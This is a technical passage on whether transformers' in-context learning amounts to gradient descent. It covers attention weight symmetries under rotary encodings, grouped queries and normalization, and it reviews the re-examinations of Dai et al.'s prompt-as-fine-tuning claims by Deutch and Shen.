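The rotation that rotary position encodings insert between key and query acts on pairs of entries. Each pair turns by an angle proportional to the distance between the two tokens, at its own speed. If $R_n$ is the rotation at distance $n$, the weights enter the score through $W_K^\top R_nW_Q$. Inserting an invertible matrix $C$ between keys and queries changes this to

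$$W_K^\top C^\top R_n\,C^{-\top}W_Q .$$

When the key and query matrices have full rank, $C$ cancels only if $C^\top$ commutes with the rotation at every distance. Such a matrix can't mix the pairs, because they rotate at different speeds, and it can only rotate and scale within each pair.

The key $(1,1)$ and the query $(1,0)$ have a score of $1$. Doubling the key's first entry and halving the query's leaves the score at $1$. But at a distance where the query turns by a right angle relative to the key, the original query becomes $(0,1)$ and the rescaled one becomes $(0,0.5)$, so the rescaling lowers the score from $1$ to $0.5$.

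Tran and colleagues proved that a single softmax layer with rotary encodings has no other symmetries except reordering the heads and the usual freedom to transform the values and undo that change in the output projection. The theorem requires that all matrices have full rank and that no two heads give the same scores at every distance. Older encodings that add a position vector to each token don't affect the symmetries, because they only shift the layer's input.

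Rotary encodings also allow a bias on the keys to affect attention, which it can't do in plain softmax attention. If the layer adds the bias before rotating the keys, the bias shifts each score by an amount that depends on the distance between the query and the key, so softmax no longer cancels the shift.

Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. Morrow points out that the heads in a group then cannot change basis independently, because applying a matrix $C$ to the shared keys requires the same compensation in every query head of the group. Swapping heads within a group, or swapping whole groups, still leaves the layer's output unchanged. Llama-2-70B, for example, has 64 query heads per layer in eight groups, with keys of length 128. The table gives the number of dimensions in which the weights of one such layer can vary without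 changing its output.

| | Plain attention | Grouped queries | Grouped queries and rotary encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between keys and queries | 1,048,576 | 131,072 | 1,024 |
| Between values and output projection | 1,048,576 | 131,072 | 131,072 |

Morrow's figure of 131,072 for the model counts only the effect of grouping, but his formula for both techniques together yields 1,024. The layer has about 151 million attention weights, so less than 0.1% of their dimensions have no effect, though that is still enough to make a comparison of raw weights meaningless.

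Normalization restricts the basis changes that all layers share. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides each token by the root mean square of its entries before each layer. Rotating the token doesn't change this number, but applying a general invertible matrix does. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* therefore allows one orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) and one positive scale for the whole network, after moving the normalization layers' learned gains into the matrices that follow them. LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the mean of the entries, so the same symmetry applies once the tokens are centred. For tokens of length 8,192, the orthogonal matrix alone has about 33.6 million free parameters, so a single coordinate of a token has no fixed meaning.

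### Why the construction cannot be looked up

Shen and colleagues objected to the gradient descent hypothesis because the weights of language models are not sparse enough. They assumed inputs and labels of 4,096 entries each, the token length of LLaMA-7B. The construction would then need more than 99.99% of the entries in $W_K$ and $W_Q$ to be zero, and about 75% of the entries in $W_V$. They measured a much lower share of near-zero weights in LLaMA-7B.

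But sparsity depends on the basis. In the running example, with the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ and the test input $0.5$, three of the four entries of $W_K$ are zero. Rotating both the tokens and the keys by 45 degrees turns the matrix into

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt] \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

Rotating a network's weight matrices can remove their zeros without changing the function it computes, as long as the embedding and other matrices change to match. Rotary encodings and RMSNorm both allow these rotations. Low sparsity is therefore evidence against the exact matrices that von Oswald and colleagues wrote down, but not against equivalent ones.

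The rank of the key-query product is a better test, because none of these symmetries changes it. For inputs with 4,096 entries, the construction needs rank 4,096. A head of LLaMA-7B has keys of length 128, which limits the rank to 128, so no single head can implement the construction at that size. The layer's 32 heads might still implement it together, or one head might run gradient descent on 128 features of its input.

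Shen and colleagues also followed the language model GPT-J through part of its training. Its ability to learn news classification from examples hardly changed, while its weights kept changing. They argue that one particular choice of weights therefore can't explain the ability. Their argument holds for individual matrices, but changing weights don't show that the mechanism changed, because symmetries allow weights to change without affecting what the model computes.

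Even with every symmetry removed, the construction needs each input and its label in one token. In text, an example usually spans several tokens, and its label is an ordinary word. The experimenter would have to find out whether earlier layers combine the input and label, and where they put the result.

The inner loss is unknown as well. In the regression experiments, the prompt poses a least-squares problem. But a language model's prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", then end with "early". These examples mainly show which task to perform, and the model must already know that the opposite of "early" is "late". Gradient descent might still play a part, for instance by adjusting a few weights on features learned in pretraining. But a test of this idea has to specify the features, the small model that uses them and the loss, and different choices give different predictions.

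Stacking layers adds ambiguities, such as the order of gradient steps. Tran and colleagues know of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

Researchers have used the interpolation test on language models only to compare them with one another. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity* aligned independently trained Pythia models using transformations that preserve each model's function, trained to lower the loss on the line between the two models. This reduced the loss barrier from 6.28 to 0.18 for models with 160 million parameters, and from 4.60 to 0.23 for models with a billion. Transformations chosen only to bring the weights close together left barriers of 6.04 and 4.75. Tran and colleagues, using their own matching method, found no low-loss line between networks fully retrained on large text collections. They caution that this doesn't rule one out, because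 a better alignment might exist. Neither result directly tests whether language models implement gradient descent, since that would require interpolating with a language model known to perform it, and the construction specifies only an attention layer.

### Does a prompt act like fine-tuning?

Researchers have no hand-built weights to compare pretrained language models against, so they have compared behaviour instead. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai et al., 2022) claims that ordinary language models implicitly fine-tune themselves on the examples in a prompt. The paper starts from the equivalence between linear attention and a gradient step on a linear layer. That equivalence holds for any weights, so the evidence for the claim has to come from the paper's measurements.

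Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) explain in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that "gradient descent" has a different meaning here than in the regression work. Here it means fine-tuning, which updates the transformer's own weights instead of a small inner model, using gradients that pass through the entire network. Panigrahi and co-authors have shown that there exist transformers that can carry out such a backward pass for a smaller transformer inside their own forward pass, but Deutch and colleagues knew of no sign that real models do this.

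Dai and co-authors tested GPT-like models on six classification datasets. They ran each model on the test question alone, on the question preceded by examples, and on the question alone after fine-tuning on the same examples. Their first measure shows whether the examples and the fine-tuning push the output of each attention layer in the same direction. It is the cosine between the change from the first run to the second and the change from the first run to the third, averaged over all layers. Their second measure is the cosine between the attention scores in the second and third runs.

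Deutch and colleagues repeated these measurements with a model of 1.3 billion parameters and found a fault in each. For the first measure, Dai and co-authors had scaled every output to length one before taking the differences. This makes unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is $z=(1,0,0)$, the examples add $(0,\sqrt3,0)$ and fine-tuning adds $(0,0,\sqrt3)$. The two changes are perpendicular, so their cosine is zero. After scaling, the differences are

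$$\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2,0\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big(-\tfrac12,0,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2\big),$$

with a cosine of $0.25$. Both contain a piece of $-z$, because adding anything perpendicular to $z$ and then shrinking the result reduces the part along $z$. The spurious similarity grows with the size of the changes, up to one half. In the real model, the scaled measure averaged $0.187$ over the six datasets, less than this example gives for two unrelated changes. Without the scaling, the average was $0.102$.

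The second measure compares the attention scores instead of their changes. If neither the examples nor the fine-tuning alters the scores much, the cosine is high regardless of the direction of the changes. Comparing the changes reduced the average from $0.435$ to $0.267$.

Dai and co-authors used random changes as a baseline for the first measure. Deutch and colleagues chose a more demanding baseline, an untrained network with the same architecture. Such a network can't learn from examples, so any similarity it shows must come from the architecture rather than a learned algorithm. They also tested a network that kept only the trained embeddings and normalization layers. The table gives the corrected measures for five datasets.

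| | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs: trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention outputs: only embeddings and normalization trained | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Attention outputs: untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention scores: trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention scores: only embeddings and normalization trained | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
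| Attention scores: untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the trained network is clearly more similar to fine-tuning than the untrained one only on CB, a small dataset. For attention scores, it leads on three of the five datasets in Deutch and colleagues' table, by a wide margin on SST5. The attention-score results don't support their conclusion that untrained models are at least as similar to fine-tuning as trained ones. Some of the similarity in attention scores may come from training, but it falls far short of showing that the model fine-tunes itself.

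Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason, called layer causality, to doubt the claim. When a model reads examples, what happens in its fifth layer depends only on the layers before it. When researchers fine-tune the model, the update to the fifth layer also depends on gradients from all the later layers. If we replaced the weights of the twentieth layer, the examples would affect the fifth layer in the same way, but its fine-tuning update would generally change. So the two procedures can't, in general, match layer by layer.

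Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a version of gradient descent without this problem. Each layer makes its own prediction of the next word, using the model's final read-out, and learns only from the error of that prediction. On average, the similarity rose from $0.102$ to $0.167$ for attention outputs and from $0.267$ to $0.336$ for attention scores. Both measures rose on five of the six datasets and fell on AGNews, a collection of news articles. But the new version also had much larger gradients, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this caused the improvement.

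### Order and output distributions

Shen and colleagues tested the most general claim, that for every pretrained transformer and every well-defined task, learning from a prompt is equivalent to gradient descent on the whole model or part of it. The result for single linear layers is weaker than this claim but stronger than showing that suitable weights exist, because training on regression prompts does find the construction. Whether pretraining on text also finds it remains unproven.

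Their first argument is about the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order has no effect. If learning from a prompt were equivalent, reordering the examples could not change the output. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews examples in ten different orders, the output probabilities varied considerably, and more than after fine-tuning with methods that can depend on the order.

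This refutes exact equivalence with batch gradient descent for that model. It doesn't rule out every stack of gradient steps, because such a stack can also depend on order when each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in language models. Suppose two layers of the construction, each with step size $0.2$, process the running example under this restriction. The first example can't attend to the second, so after the first layer its label reflects a step on one example instead of two. The network predicts $0.63$ with $(1,2)$ first and $0.64$ with $(2,3)$ first. Without the restriction, it predicts $0.6$ in either order. We should therefore expect gradient descent in such an architecture to be sensitive to order, although this calculation doesn't show how sensitive it should be in LLaMA-7B. Deutch and colleagues make the related reply that processing the examples one at a time removes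 the contradiction, and that Dai and co-authors had done so.

Shen and colleagues then compared complete output distributions. They gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight examples from four classification datasets, either in the prompt or as training data for 200 passes of gradient descent, with four learning rates. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one middle or deep layer, since the construction stores its initial linear model in $W_V$. Besides accuracy, they measured how many of the ten most probable next tokens prompting and fine-tuning shared, and how well the probabilities of those tokens agreed.

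Shen and colleagues found a clear gap between prompting and fine-tuning on all these measures. Two prompts with the same examples in a different order gave much more similar outputs than a prompt and a fine-tuned model did. Fine-tuning on eight examples also generalized poorly, reaching 42% accuracy on AGNews and 49% on SST-2, a set of film reviews. With 512 examples, accuracy rose to 69% and 75%, which they describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples.

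One of Shen and colleagues' controls weakens their conclusion. Most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates or numbers of passes also had little in common, so the mismatch between gradient descent and prompting may come from the choice of settings. Two hundred passes over eight examples is also very different from the few steps that the regression work attributes to a forward pass, and they note that gradient descent overfits such small samples.

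Fine-tuning $W_V$ doesn't reproduce the construction's gradient either. The construction reduces squared error on labels stored in the tokens, within one layer, whereas the experiment reduced the error of the model's final word prediction, using gradients that passed back through all the later layers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all the parts of the network that might be the inner model. Their results therefore count against the idea that a prompt acts like ordinary fine-tuning, but provide little evidence for or against a small inner model that nobody has yet specified. Von Oswald and colleagues had limited their explanation of the mechanism to regression problems.

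Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis and accept that their universal version may be too strong. A weaker version might cover only certain tasks or numbers of examples, but they could not say which. The models in both re-examinations date from early 2023 or before. Current models are larger and usually receive extensive further training after pretraining, so any claim about them requires measuring the similarities and gaps again.
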